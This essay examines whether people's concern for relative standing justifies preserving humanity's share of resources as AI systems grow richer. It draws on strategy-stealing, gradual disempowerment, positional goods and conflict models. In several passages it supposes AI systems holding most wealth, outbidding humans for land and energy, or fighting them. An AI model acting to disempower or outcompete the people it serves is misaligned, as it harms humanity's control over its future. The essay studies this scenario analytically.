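# Relative standing and positional values as a reason to preserve humanity's share of resources

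## Shares, amounts and relative standing

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act on what people want. Researchers disagree about what such systems should secure for people. One proposal is share preservation, which holds that humanity's proportional share of the world's resources and influence should not fall because of AI. A proportional share is a fraction of the total, and it can move in the opposite direction from absolute resources, the amount someone holds regardless of what others hold.

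One reason to preserve humanity's share of resources is that people care about their status and how their wealth compares with their rivals'. A smaller share might therefore be a loss to them even if they had more of everything.

Suppose the world economy grows 1,000-fold while humanity's share of it falls from 100% to 10%, with AI systems owning the rest. Humans are then 100 times richer than before. They have probably lost nothing in housing, medicine or energy, but whether they have lost standing depends on whom they compare themselves with. People who compare themselves with their neighbours, who are also 100 times richer, have the same standing as before. The AI systems' wealth lowers people's standing only if they compare themselves with AI systems.

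*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future much like this one and calls it relative disempowerment. Wages shrink towards zero as a share of the economy, people live on capital income or state transfers, and fast growth hides the fact that AI systems now make most economic decisions. Kulveit and colleagues count this as an enormous loss even if nobody lives worse than today, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards ends of its own choosing. That reason concerns what humans could have done with the other 900 units and has little to do with status. A person with large unfinished plans may regret the 10% share for this reason, while an envious person may regret it because of standing.

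### How keeping a share became a goal

The idea owes much to *The strategy-stealing assumption* by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to shape the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous one that gains them about as much flexible influence. Flexible influence means resources and power that their holders can decide how to use later. Humans need this flexibility because they have not yet worked out what they want, whereas an AI with one fixed goal does not have this problem. The name comes from game theory and does not imply theft or spying. Christiano explained in the comments that an aligned AI would find its plan using the same procedure the unaligned AI used to find its own.

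The assumption rests on a symmetry argument in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*, by the researcher Jessica Taylor. In Taylor's model, each of *n* players chooses an action, and each then receives a share. No share is negative, and the shares always add up to 1. The game is symmetric, meaning that if players trade places, their shares trade places with them and nothing else changes. Some unknown fact about the environment may affect which actions lead to larger shares.

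Suppose an unaligned AI controls one player in a hundred and humans control the other 99. The humans split into 99 groups, each the size of the AI, and each group independently picks its action by the same rule the AI uses, which may be random. No group then differs from the AI in any way that affects the payout, so all hundred have the same expected share. These shares sum to 1, so each is 1% and the humans' total is 99%. In general, for any whole number *k* above 1, a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players can secure an expected share of at least (*k* − 1)/*k*, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. The humans don't need a good forecast of the environment. The 99 groups also don't need to coordinate, which removes the worry that a small coalition could spy on a large one more easily than the reverse.

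The guarantee protects only majorities. Taylor also constructs games in which any majority can take almost everything. The payout goes to whoever picked the most popular action, so the majority agrees at random on one of very many actions, and outsiders have to guess which. The result would therefore guarantee no minimum share to a humanity that had already fallen to 10%. Even for majorities the protection comes in steps, since a reader of Taylor's post pointed out that there are games in which a coalition just short of two-thirds of the players cannot get more than half. The humans must also know the AI's strategy well enough to copy it. Taylor regards this as a serious difficulty, because in the real world the best way to gather resources depends on where one is. The humans would have to copy a way of turning circumstances into a plan, and it is not obvious how to infer that from another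 agent's behaviour.

All of this concerns whether a share can be kept. In the comments under Christiano's post, Wei Dai observed that people were using one phrase for two claims. The narrow claim is about capturing flexible influence. The stronger claim adds that, given the nature of the universe and human values, capturing it would lead to an acceptable outcome. Dai also found "assumption" an odd word for something people were in practice trying to bring about, and argued that it makes sense as a goal only if humans would get most of what they really want that way and making the assumption true is not too hard. Christiano replied that the word referred to a premise for arguments of the form "under this assumption, this AI would do acceptably well", and that a better name for the research goal of making it true would be welcome. The exchange left open whether keeping a share is good enough.

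In Christiano's framework, a share of resources has instrumental value because humans will later spend it on whatever they decide they want. A person with positional values, meaning preferences about their standing relative to others, may want a larger share for its own sake. This is another reason to preserve humanity's share, and Taylor's theorem neither supports nor undermines it.

### When share and amount come apart

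The amount someone holds is their share multiplied by the total. With a fixed total, share and amount rise and fall together, and one party gains only what others lose. Eric Drexler's essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* starts from this case, with two actors whose holdings sum to 1, and then lets the total grow. After a 50% expansion both actors can gain at once, though each still has a strong incentive to grab most of the pie. After a 1,000-fold expansion, Drexler argues, getting a substantial part of the growth matters far more than whether that part is 50% or 90%. (How much more depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value to its owner.)

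If humanity starts with everything, it ends up with more resources than it had as long as its share stays above one divided by the growth factor. That threshold is two-thirds if the economy grows by 50% and 0.1% if it grows 1,000-fold. The outcomes below are invented, with today's economy set at 1.

| Outcome | Total | Humans hold | AI systems hold | Humanity's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
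| Fast growth, AI systems own most | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Fast growth, humans own everything | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 100% |
| Slow growth, humans own everything | 5 | 5 | 0 | 100% |
| Moderate growth, humans own everything | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100% |

If the economy will grow to 1,000 units in any case, keeping the whole share leaves humans with 1,000 units instead of 100, which people can prefer without caring about status. But keeping the share may require holding AI systems back so that the economy grows only fivefold, leaving humans with 5 units instead of 100. Which case the future resembles depends on whether competition with AI is like a contest over a fixed total, which is a separate question from what people value.

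The argument from standing can be tested by comparing the two outcomes in which humans hold exactly 100. AI systems own nothing in one and 900 in the other. If humans are worse off in the second, the AI systems' holdings must be the cause, but the reason may be that AI systems nine times richer than humans are dangerous, rather than that humans have lost status. Drexler treats status and power separately. Drexler grants that status can set people's interests against each other, and thinks that vast growth eases the problem "to some degree", because very unequal wealth becomes compatible with high living standards for everyone. Drexler considers the value people place on power over others harder to deal with, and groups it with questions of security.

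### Veblen, Hirsch and positional goods

The economist Thorstein Veblen argued in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899) that people accumulate wealth largely to win esteem, and that they display it through conspicuous consumption, which is spending meant to be seen by others. He thought this competition never ends, because people soon come to see each gain as normal and start comparing themselves with others again from that new level.

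The term "positional good" comes from Fred Hirsch, whose *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) tried to explain why growth in rich countries disappointed the people it enriched. Hirsch distinguished the material economy, where rising productivity can keep expanding output, from the positional economy, which covers things that are scarce in an absolute or socially imposed sense or that crowding spoils. He never gave a compact definition of a positional good, so Tyssedal (2025) reconstructs one in *What is a positional good?* as, roughly, a scarce good whose supply nobody can increase much, at least for some time or without making the good worse.

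Several kinds of goods are positional. Nature or history limits the number of Old Master paintings and unspoilt landscapes. A quiet suburb or an undiscovered holiday spot gets worse as more people arrive, even though they didn't want it for its rarity. Owners of status symbols do enjoy them for being scarce, so making more of them destroys their appeal. The limit can also be a political choice. Fred Hirsch's son Donald Hirsch, in reflections that accompany the *Note Biografiche* on his father, suggests that if the world agreed to a permanent cap on carbon emissions, the right to emit would become a positional good.

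Growth cannot supply positional goods to everyone. The encyclopedia entry *Positional economy* notes that higher productivity does not let everyone be president of the company. When two houses come up for sale in a sought-after neighbourhood, the two highest bidders get them, however rich the losing bidders have become. Relative income decides who gets such goods, and in Tyssedal's reading this is presumably why Hirsch chose the word "positional".

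Many economists, following Robert Frank, use the term more narrowly, for goods whose value to their holder depends on how much of them others have. This difference matters a good deal once AI systems are among the owners. For a good in fixed supply, any rich bidder is a threat, whether or not anyone envies that bidder. Kulveit and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which AI systems compete for land, energy and raw materials until people in a wealthy economy struggle to afford necessities, which is an absolute loss. A good that people want for the distinction it confers loses value only when someone in the owner's reference group (the people or other agents the owner compares themselves with) gets more of it. If AI systems are outside that group, the good still confers distinction whether they own 900 units or 900,000.

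### Relative in what sense, and for whom

"Relative" can refer to a share, a rank or a ratio to a particular rival, and these can differ. In the earlier example, humans hold 100 units and AI systems hold 900. If a single AI system owns all 900, humanity as a bloc has a 10% share, ranks second, and has one-ninth of its rival's wealth. If the 900 are divided equally among a hundred separate AI systems, humanity's share is still 10%, but it ranks first, with about eleven times the wealth of any rival. People who mind ranking second have no complaint about this distribution, but both distributions are equally bad by the standard of preserving humanity's share.

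It also matters who holds the share. If every human's wealth rises 100-fold in the 1,000-unit economy, an individual's rank among humans and ratio to any neighbour stay the same, while the individual's fraction of the whole economy falls by nine-tenths. A nation's share of the whole economy can fall while its share of human wealth rises. Suppose a country owns 20% of the world today and ends up with half of what humans own in the larger economy. It has 50 units where it once had 0.2. Its share of the whole economy has dropped to 5%, but its share of human wealth has more than doubled, which a government preoccupied with rival governments would consider a success. Share preservation concerns humanity as a whole and is compatible with any division of wealth among humans, since humanity's share would be 100% even if one family owned the entire economy.

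### The argument from standing

Spelled out, the argument for share preservation runs as follows.

1. People value their standing relative to others.
2. The standing they value depends on how much AI systems hold.
3. Values of this kind should guide what alignment aims at.
4. Therefore alignment should aim to preserve humanity's proportional share.

Evidence that people compare themselves with colleagues or neighbours supports premise 1 but does not bear on premise 2. Someone can mind very much that a cousin earns more and not care how much a foreign sovereign wealth fund holds, and people might see AI systems as they see the cousin or as they see the fund. AI wealth could also hurt people's standing indirectly, if a few humans own the AI systems. But then the painful comparison is with those owners, humanity's share has not fallen, and the remedy would lie in how humans divide wealth among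 themselves.

Premise 3 is a moral claim, so a person could accept everything psychologists and economists find about rivalry and still deny that anyone should build the future around it.

The three premises do not establish the conclusion on their own. It requires that the standing people care about is a share, rather than a rank or a ratio, and that they care about humanity's standing as well as their own. The loss of standing must also be weighed against any gains from accepting it. The loss could be real but small beside a hundredfold gain in wealth, and people who value standing would then have a stronger reason to let the share fall than to preserve it.

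## Preference models of when a smaller share is a loss

Economists weigh standing against wealth by putting both into a utility function, a formula that assigns higher numbers to outcomes people prefer. They can use it to calculate how much people would have to care about standing for a 10% share of an economy 1,000 times larger to be worse than what they have today. The answer depends mostly on how quickly the value of extra wealth declines as people get richer and on whose wealth counts in the comparison.

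### Duesenberry and the Joneses

The economist James Duesenberry brought relative income into the theory of consumption in 1949 to solve a puzzle about saving. Rich households saved a larger fraction of their income than poor households, yet the national saving rate had not risen as the United States grew richer. According to McCormick (2018), in *James Duesenberry as a practitioner of behavioral economics*, Duesenberry argued that people feel pressure to spend when they keep seeing better goods than their own, and that poorer people see such goods more often. If everyone's income doubles, each household still sees as many better goods as before, so the saving rate does not change. According to the encyclopedia entry *Relative Income Hypothesis*, utility in Duesenberry's theory depends on the ratio of a person's consumption to a weighted average of other people's.

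Financial economists later took up relative consumption because standard utility functions could not explain why shares had earned about 6% a year more than safe government bills. Abel (1990), in *Asset Prices Under Habit Formation and Catching Up with the Joneses*, measured each person's consumption against the previous period's average. Gali (1994), in *Keeping Up with the Joneses*, also studied investors who care about other people's consumption, and in that version the benchmark is the current average. Abel (2006), in *Equity Premia with Benchmark Levels of Consumption*, covers both cases with one formula, in which a person's satisfaction rises with

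*c*^(1−γ) · (*c*/*v*)^γ

Here *c* is the person's own consumption, *v* is the benchmark, and γ is a weight between 0 and 1. Only absolute consumption matters at γ = 0, while only the ratio of *c* to *v* matters at γ = 1, so people do not mind whether everyone's consumption doubles or halves. Abel ruled out γ = 1 in a related model where the size of the economy could vary, because a planner trying to benefit such people would have no reason to prefer a large economy to a small one.

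Clark, Frijters and Shields (2008), in *Relative Income, Happiness, and Utility*, used relative income to explain the Easterlin paradox. Within a country, richer people report being happier than poorer people, but average happiness in rich countries has barely moved as those countries have grown richer. One of their formulas is

*U* = *b*₁ · *y*/(*y* + *A*) + *b*₂ · ln(*y*/*ȳ*)

where *y* is a person's income, *ȳ* is the average income in their country, and *A*, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are positive constants. The *b*₁ term represents consumption and has a ceiling, so extra income adds less and less to it. The *b*₂ term represents status. It does not change when all incomes rise in the same proportion, and a 1% lead over one's neighbours adds as much to it in a rich country as in a poor one. In a rich country, an individual can therefore still gain a good deal by getting ahead, while the country as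 a whole gains almost nothing from growth.

### The opening example in numbers

A similar formula can represent the trade-off between humanity's wealth and its share:

*U* = (1 − *g*) · *x*/(1 + *x*) + *g* · *s*

Here *x* is humanity's absolute resources (today's amount is 1), *s* is humanity's share, and *g* is the weight people put on standing. The term *x*/(1 + *x*) equals 0.5 today, so people already have half the satisfaction that absolute wealth could ever give them.

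Now let the economy grow 1,000-fold while humanity's share falls to 10%, so that *x* goes from 1 to 100 and *s* from 1 to 0.1. At *g* = 0.4:

- Today, *U* = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.70.
- After the growth, *U* = 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.1 ≈ 0.63.

People are worse off, although they are 100 times richer. At *g* = 0.3 they are better off, since *U* rises from 0.65 to 0.72. The break-even weight is about 0.35.

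At *g* = 0.4, people still put more weight on absolute wealth than on standing, but standing decides the outcome because the benefits of wealth level off. The hundredfold gain raises the wealth term, which cannot exceed 1, from 0.50 to 0.99. Even unlimited wealth would raise *U* only to 0.64 if humanity's share stayed at 10%. With 100 times today's wealth, people would need a share of about 26% to be as well off as they are now.

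The break-even weight therefore depends heavily on how satisfied people already are. Replacing 1 + *x* in the formula with *A* + *x*, as in Clark and colleagues' version, and varying *A* gives these results:

| Absolute wants satisfied today | Satisfied with 100 times the wealth | Break-even *g* |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 91% | 0.48 |
| 50% | 99% | 0.35 |
| 91% | 99.9% | 0.09 |

If people today already get nearly all the benefit that money can give them, even a slight concern for relative standing makes a smaller share a loss.

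Abel's formula has no ceiling, and it gives a different result. With humanity's share in place of the ratio *c*/*v*, the value of the outcome relative to today is 100^(1−γ) × 0.1^γ, which equals 10^(2−3γ). This is above 1 whenever γ is below two-thirds, and at γ = 0.4 it is about 6.3, a large improvement. The weights in the two formulas are not on a common scale, but growth plays a different role in each. In Abel's formula, enough growth can make up for any fall in share short of losing everything, as long as people care at all about absolute consumption. When absolute wants have a ceiling, growth may not be able to make up for the fall.

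Clark and colleagues assumed the ceiling; they say they chose their formula so that the benefit of a general rise in income would tend to zero. The assumption is plausible for food and housing, but less so for someone who wants centuries of healthy life or has a project that could use any amount of money. Such a person might be far from satisfied at 100 times today's wealth, and would then regret the growth only if they cared a lot about standing.

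Surveys estimate the degree of positionality, the fraction of the benefit of an extra unit of income that comes from improved relative standing, which is a different quantity from *g*. While humans own everything, an extra unit of resources cannot raise their share, so the degree of positionality in the formula is zero whatever *g* is. If humans hold 100 units and AI systems hold 900, then at *g* = 0.3 about 80% of the benefit to humans of one more unit comes from the rise in their share, yet people still prefer this outcome to today's. A population could therefore give strongly positional answers about its next unit of income and still be glad that the economy had grown. The surveys also ask about other people's incomes, so they do not measure any concern for humanity's share.

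### If humans compare themselves only with humans

In the worked example, every unit that AI systems own lowers people's standing. Suppose instead that *s* is a person's wealth divided by the average wealth of humans. For someone with average wealth, *s* is 1 today and stays 1 if every human becomes 100 times richer. At *g* = 0.4, their utility rises from 0.70 to 0.99. It also rises at every other weight below 1, and at *g* = 1 it does not change.

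The main theoretical objection to the argument from standing is that equal proportional changes leave everyone's standing as it was. Clark and colleagues build this property, called scale invariance, into their general definition of status. It holds for losses too. If AI systems took 90% of today's resources, the economy did not grow, and every human lost the same proportion, utility would fall from 0.70 to about 0.45, but only because people had become poorer in absolute terms. Someone who compares themselves only with other humans therefore has no reason based on standing to care about humanity's share, however competitive they are.

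The objection is weaker if the loss falls unevenly, because some people then drop behind others. But status is zero-sum in Clark and colleagues' model, so the people who move ahead gain what those who drop behind lose. The complaint is then about how humans divide their wealth, as it is when a few humans own the AI systems.

Some standard models are not scale-invariant, but they don't support the argument for preserving humanity's share either. In Abel's "catching up" version, people compare themselves with the previous period's average. If human wealth doubles every period, everyone has twice that average and feels ahead for as long as the growth continues. Slowing the economy to protect humanity's share would reduce that feeling. People may also compare by difference, minding how many units they are behind. If the economy grows 1,000-fold and AI systems own 90% of it, a household with half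 its neighbour's wealth and the neighbour could both become 100 times richer, and the gap between them would grow 100-fold. If humans owned the whole economy, both could become 1,000 times richer, and the gap would grow 1,000-fold. Judging by the gap alone, the poorer household should prefer the future in which AI systems own most things.

A better answer to the objection is that people may care about the standing of a group they belong to. Clark and colleagues add a term to their formula for the average income in a person's country relative to the average across a set of countries, to represent the benefit of living in a relatively successful country. Each country then does best when it is rich and its neighbours are poor. Clark and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why countries compete over growth even though gains in relative position cancel out across the world. If we treat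 humanity as the country and AI systems as its neighbours, AI wealth lowers human utility even if no individual envies an AI system.

Clark and colleagues' term compares averages, however, so applying it requires counting the AI systems. About 8 billion people would own the 100 human units. If more than 72 billion AI systems owned the other 900, the average AI system would be poorer than the average human, and humanity would be ahead by this measure with only a tenth of the wealth. It's not obvious how to count AI systems when one program can run as a million copies. Comparing total holdings, as a share does, avoids this problem. The argument from standing therefore works only if people care how much humanity as a whole owns relative to AI systems as a whole, which is an empirical question.

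### Ratio, difference and rank

Suppose that people do care about relative standing, that all AI systems form one rival bloc, and that total resources are fixed at 100 units. Standing could still mean several things.

| Humanity's share | Ratio to the AI bloc | Gap in units | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 | +98 | First |
| 90% | 9 | +80 | First |
| 51% | 1.04 | +2 | First |
| 49% | 0.96 | −2 | Second |
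| 10% | 0.11 | −80 | Second |
| 1% | 0.01 | −98 | Second |

If people value the share itself, each percentage point matters equally. If they value the ratio *s*/(1 − *s*), where *s* is humanity's share, they should fight hardest over the first few points, because the ratio drops from 99 to 9 when the share falls from 99% to 90%. A fall from 49% to 10% lowers the ratio by less than 1, and by then they would have little left to protect. If they value the logarithm of the ratio, a fall from 99% to 90% is exactly as large a loss as a fall from 10% to 1%, and the points in the middle matter least.

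The benchmark matters too. The table compares humanity's holdings with the rival's alone. If the benchmark were the average of the two blocs, it would include humanity's own holdings, and the ratio would be exactly twice humanity's share, a linear function of that share. Two people who both say they care about humanity's wealth relative to the average could therefore disagree a great deal about how bad it would be to lose the first 10%, because only one of them includes humanity in the average.

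Someone who cared only about humanity's rank would see a smaller share as a loss only if it lowered that rank. With one rival, they would be indifferent between 49% and 1%, which both put humanity second, and between 99% and 51%, which both put it first. The share needed to rank first falls as the number of equal rivals grows. If *n* AI systems hold equal shares of everything that humans do not, humanity ranks first as long as its share is above 1/(*n* + 1), which is about 1% for a hundred rivals.

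When total resources are fixed, the gap between humanity's holdings and the rest is linear in humanity's share, but the gap also grows with the economy. At a 10% share, humanity is 80 units behind in an economy of 100 units and 800 behind in an economy of 1,000. Growth would therefore widen the gap even if humanity's share stayed constant. As long as that share was below half, people who care about the gap would prefer a smaller economy, leaving aside the effect of growth on their absolute wealth.

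#### Evidence on which form people use

Research on comparisons among humans gives some indication of which form is realistic. Ono and Yamada (2012), in *Difference or Ratio*, used a survey in which 10,203 people in Japan chose between hypothetical combinations of their own income and the social average. The difference between the two incomes explained the choices far better than the ratio did, scoring 0.23 against 0.005 on a standard measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1. But neither model included a separate term for absolute income. Each extra unit of a person's own income raises the difference by one unit, whatever the social average is, so the difference may have fitted better partly because respondents simply wanted more money.

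Their interest in the question came from macroeconomics. When everyone is rich, an extra unit of wealth hardly changes the ratio of a person's wealth to the average, but it still changes the difference by a whole unit. In the difference version, the desire to hold more wealth for status therefore never weakens, and in their model this can keep people from spending enough to employ everyone. Under that version, standing would still matter in a very rich economy, as it did after the hundredfold growth in the worked example, because the desire for it persists while other wants weaken.

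*The Joneses Visit an Economics Lab* (Freer, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models of comparison in an experiment. Participants earned money by working on a task and could spend some of it on digital decals, which had no use except that the other members of their group could see them. In later rounds, participants could revise their purchases after seeing what the others had bought. Their spending rose roughly one-for-one with the group's average. Models based on rank did badly, because someone who wants to outrank another person should spend slightly more than that person, and few participants did.

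The best-fitting model adds up a person's separate comparisons with each peer. Being behind hurts more than being ahead by the same amount pleases, and each further unit of distance matters less in either direction. The curve is S-shaped and steepest at equality, so it falls between a model in which satisfaction changes linearly with the gap and one in which only rank matters. If people felt this way about humanity and an AI bloc, falling slightly behind would hurt a good deal, but being 800 units behind might feel hardly worse than being 80 behind.

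Adding up separate comparisons also limits how much one very rich peer can affect a person's standing. If a person has a hundred peers and one is an AI system, changes in that system's wealth can move the person's standing by at most 1% of its full range, even if the system owns most of the world. Under a linear comparison with the group's average, the same system could raise the average without limit, and the person's standing would fall as the average rose.

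Spending patterns cannot fully settle whether other people's wealth is a loss. In the simplest model that Freer and colleagues consider, utility is a person's own spending on the visible good minus a multiple of the group's average. Other people's spending then makes each participant worse off, but nothing the participant chooses can reduce the harm. Every level of spending is equally good for them, so no pattern of spending could confirm or refute the model. Dupor and Liu, cited by Abel, distinguish jealousy, where other people's consumption lowers one's utility, from keeping up with the Joneses, where it makes one's own extra consumption more valuable. The argument from standing depends on jealousy, but experiments on spending mostly detect keeping up with the Joneses.

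#### Whether equality is enough

All of these forms leave open whether people would be content to be equal. Duesenberry assumed that with equal incomes the pressure to spend more would ease. Veblen thought that people want to outdo everyone else, so no distribution of wealth could satisfy them. McCormick points out that economists have not resolved this empirical disagreement. If Duesenberry was right and the same holds between humanity and AI systems, standing would give people a reason to keep about half of all resources but little reason to keep more. The same follows if people compare themselves only with those who have more, as some of the models that Freer and colleagues review assume. Humanity's share could then fall from 100% to 50% against a single rival without causing envy.

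Proportional share is therefore exactly the right measure only for people who compare humanity's holdings with everything humans and AI systems own together, and who mind each lost percentage point equally. People who instead use the ratio of humanity's holdings to those of all AI systems combined would agree that a larger share is better, but would disagree with the first group about how much wealth to give up for it at each level. Most changes in share don't matter to people who care about rank. People who care about gaps can lose standing in a growing economy even if humanity's share stays constant.

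### Why evolution might have made happiness relative

Envy may run so deep in human nature that people would feel it towards any richer agent, including an AI system. Whether that is likely depends on why people compare themselves with others. Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, treat happiness as a measuring instrument that helps people choose between actions, and argue that evolution favours one that measures success in relative terms.

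The 2005 working version of Rayo and Becker's paper describes a hunter-gatherer looking for fruit. The brain can produce only a limited range of happiness, and it can't tell two options apart if their expected happiness is nearly the same. Happiness therefore guides choices best when it is most sensitive to differences near the harvest that a good choice would produce, much as a pupil widens in the dark to make faint differences visible. In the simplest version of the model, it is best for the forager to be happy if the harvest reaches the amount expected from the best choice, and unhappy otherwise, with nothing in between. Smoother versions produce S-shaped curves like the one that fitted Freer and colleagues' data.

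Other people's harvests help to set the threshold. Suppose a forager's harvest is

*y* = *e* + *h* + *z*

where *e* is how well the forager chose (1 at best), *h* is the effect of the season on everyone, and *z* is individual luck. If the others choose well and their luck averages out, the average harvest is 1 + *h*. Subtracting it from the forager's own harvest leaves (*e* − 1) + *z*. The season has dropped out, and what remains depends on the forager's choice and luck. A person who feels good about beating the average is therefore getting better feedback than one who feels good about a large harvest, which may only mean that the weather was kind.

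In this model only the amount of fruit affects reproduction, so having more than the neighbours is of no benefit in itself. Comparing harvests helps show whether someone chose well because the neighbours faced the same season. An AI system's income would be very little evidence of whether a human had chosen well, unless the two did similar work under similar conditions. The model therefore gives no general reason to expect human happiness to depend on how much AI systems own. Rayo and Becker note that comparisons would also arise if relative success brought direct advantages. Competition for mates might be an example, but AI systems do not compete with humans for mates.

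The model also implies that people get used to a lower position, so a neighbour who has always been richer hurts them less than one who has just overtaken them. When differences between individuals persist over time, the threshold becomes the person's own previous harvest plus the latest change in the average. Suppose a forager always gathers 10 units and the average rises permanently from 10 to 15. In the season of the rise, the threshold is 10 + 5 = 15, and the forager falls short. In the next season the average doesn't change, so the threshold returns to 10 and the forager meets it, despite still gathering less than everyone else.

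So even if AI systems did count as peers, a fall in humanity's share from 100% to 10% would hurt people only for as long as the share kept falling. On this account, standing gives people a reason to care how fast their share falls but little reason to care where it ends up. Rayo and Becker's conclusions concern innate feelings that people retain from ancestral conditions, and culture may have added others that do not fade in this way. Rayo and Becker also suggest that a person who adapts to a neighbour's success may be switching to a different reference group, and they knew of no satisfactory formal model of how people choose one.

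## Competition models of scarcity, conflict and waste

People who never compare themselves with anyone can still have reasons to want a large share of the world's resources. If humans and AI systems bid for the same land, the richer side gets more of it, and if they fight, the stronger side is more likely to win. Both reasons can lead people who feel no envy to act as though they cared about standing. People who do care about standing can sometimes also gain by making everyone poorer, if that raises their own share.

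### Bidding for land and energy

Suppose the stock of land is fixed and everyone spends the same fraction *a* of their wealth on it. The price settles where total spending buys the whole stock, so it rises in proportion to total wealth. Each buyer's share of the spending, and therefore of the land, equals their share of the wealth. In the opening example, humans spend 100 times as much on land as before, but land costs 1,000 times as much, so they get a tenth of it. The same is true of energy if nobody can produce more.

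Humans may still be better off overall. A standard formula for people who always spend a fraction *a* of their wealth on land is

*U* = (other goods)^(1−*a*) · (land)^*a*

With 100 times as many other goods and a tenth of the land, their utility changes by a factor of 100^(1−*a*) × 0.1^*a*, or 10^(2−3*a*). At *a* = 0.3, it rises about 13-fold. Abel's formula for people who value humanity's share for its own sake is the same, with the weight γ in place of *a*. A desire for land would therefore lead someone to exactly the same choices between wealth and share as a desire for standing.

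The calculation assumes that AI systems want land as much as humans do. If the fraction of their wealth they spent on land were a ninth of the fraction humans spend, humans would get half the land. If they had no use for land, humans would get all of it. But AI systems that needed sites and power for data centres might spend a larger fraction than humans.

It also matters who initially owns the land. At *a* = 0.1, all the land in the 1,000-unit economy is worth 100 units. Humans who owned every plot and nothing else would therefore have 100 units of wealth, and they would choose to sell 90% of their land because they preferred other goods. The high price makes these owners rich but hurts humans who rent or still hope to buy.

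As Tyssedal explains, Hirsch thought that excess demand for positional goods can lead to bidding, to crowding or, where the good is a leadership job, to employers demanding ever longer educations for the same posts. AI wealth matters most directly where people bid. Hirsch drew on the economist Roy Harrod, who used the term "oligarchic wealth" for satisfactions that only a minority could ever have, such as living in the most desirable part of New York.

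Hirsch called competition for positional goods zero-sum. Tyssedal objects that the supply of many such goods is nearly but not completely fixed, since a suburb can often take a few more houses without losing its character. The supply of energy is even less fixed if a growing economy can build more power plants.

Societies can also allocate scarce goods without an auction. In *Note Biografiche*, Donald Hirsch considers giving every Londoner the same amount of road space, or giving countries emission rights in proportion to population. Humans could similarly reserve land or energy for themselves while letting their share of everything else fall. If people could sell these rights, Hirsch expects poorer holders would tend to sell, but they would do so because they wanted something else more.

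#### Rank as a means to a match

Wealth can help people get scarce things that are not for sale. Cole, Mailath and Postlewaite (1992), in *Social Norms, Savings Behavior, and Growth*, modelled parents who save so that their sons can marry well. The women differ in a quality that nobody can buy, and every man wants a wife with more of it. The women prefer richer men because couples share what they consume. The richest son therefore marries the woman with the most of this quality, the second richest marries the next, and so on. A son's rank in wealth determines his match, although nobody in the model wants rank for its own sake.

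In Cole and colleagues' two-period example, all the fathers start equally rich. Any father could copy any other, so in equilibrium they must all be equally well off. The father whose son makes the worst match has no reason to save more than he would without competition for matches. Every other father saves extra until the sacrifice exactly cancels the benefit of his son's better match. The fathers gain nothing from the extra saving, although their daughters-in-law enjoy the larger inheritances.

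The race depends on a social norm that wealth confers status. If families inherited their status instead, they would have less reason to accumulate. AI systems are not rivals for spouses, so this version of the model gives humans no reason to care about AI wealth. But Cole and colleagues also list public decisions and "a respectful audience when one speaks" among the goods that markets don't allocate. AI systems could compete with humans for influence over those decisions, and perhaps for that audience, and a human who lost out would lose something practical.

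### Conflict and relative gains

Economists who study conflict often assume that a side's chance of winning is

*p* = *m*/(*m* + *m*′)

where *m* is the amount it commits to the fight and *m*′ is the amount its rival commits. A side with 40 units facing a side with 60 wins 40% of the time. If both become ten times richer, the odds do not change, so growth makes neither side safer. If humans with 100 units fought AI systems with 900, and both committed the same fraction of their wealth, humans would have a 10% chance of winning. Their chance would equal their proportional share, which gives anyone who wants to survive a reason to preserve it.

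This formula is not the only plausible one. Hirshleifer, in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compares it with a version in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two sides' commitments and follows an S-shaped logistic curve:

*p* = 1/(1 + *e*^(*k*(*m*′ − *m*)))

With *k* = 0.05, a side with 40 units against 60 wins 27% of the time. If both sides double their commitments, the gap widens to 40 units and the weaker side's chance drops to 12%, although its share is unchanged. Hwang reports that there is no consensus on which form is more realistic, even though the choice can drastically change a conflict model's predictions. A constant share may therefore fail to keep the weaker side as safe as it was. But a small share may be enough if the weaker side can do unacceptable damage to any attacker, however strong, as in the usual example of nuclear deterrence.

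Political scientists argued in the 1980s and 1990s about whether fears of this kind prevent states from cooperating. One camp held that states mainly care how much they gain themselves, and that international institutions help them cooperate by making it harder to cheat. Joseph Grieco replied in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) that states also worry about who gains more, because a partner may later become an enemy. Grieco wrote a state's utility as

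*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

where *V* is its own gain, *W* is its partner's, and *k* measures its sensitivity to the gap, which is larger when relations are worse. In the opening example, humans gain 99 units and AI systems gain 900, so *U* = 99 − 801*k*. Humans would turn down a hundredfold increase in their wealth if *k* were above about 0.12.

Duncan Snidal argued in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that this effect is strong only when there are two parties. Suppose a deal gives one state 3 units and its partner 6. If they are the only two states, the first falls 3 units behind. If there are also 99 bystanders who gain nothing, the other 100 states gain an average of 0.06 units, and the first state gains 2.94 more than that. A state that refuses such deals risks falling behind the states that accept them. Grieco's worry would therefore apply most strongly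 if all AI systems acted as one bloc, and less if humans could choose among many independent AI systems as partners.

Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) models states that want only to be well off in absolute terms, not relative to others. But a state that gains more today can use its advantage in a war tomorrow. States therefore refuse deals that favour the other side when the losses from fighting would be small enough for war to be a real possibility. With the same values, they accept those deals when the losses would be large enough to rule war out.

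### Why these reasons are not positional values

Powell's point also applies to the argument from standing. A person who objects to AI systems owning 900 units may fear being outbid or attacked, and that fear would go away if the danger did. If humans had a guaranteed stock of land and energy and AI systems could not harm them, anyone who still minded how much AI systems owned would have either a positional value or some unfinished project that needed the other 900 units.

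Reserved land addresses the worry about bidding, and reliable limits on what AI systems can do address the worry about conflict. Both remedies are compatible with humanity holding a small share of resources, but neither helps people who simply dislike being poorer than AI systems.

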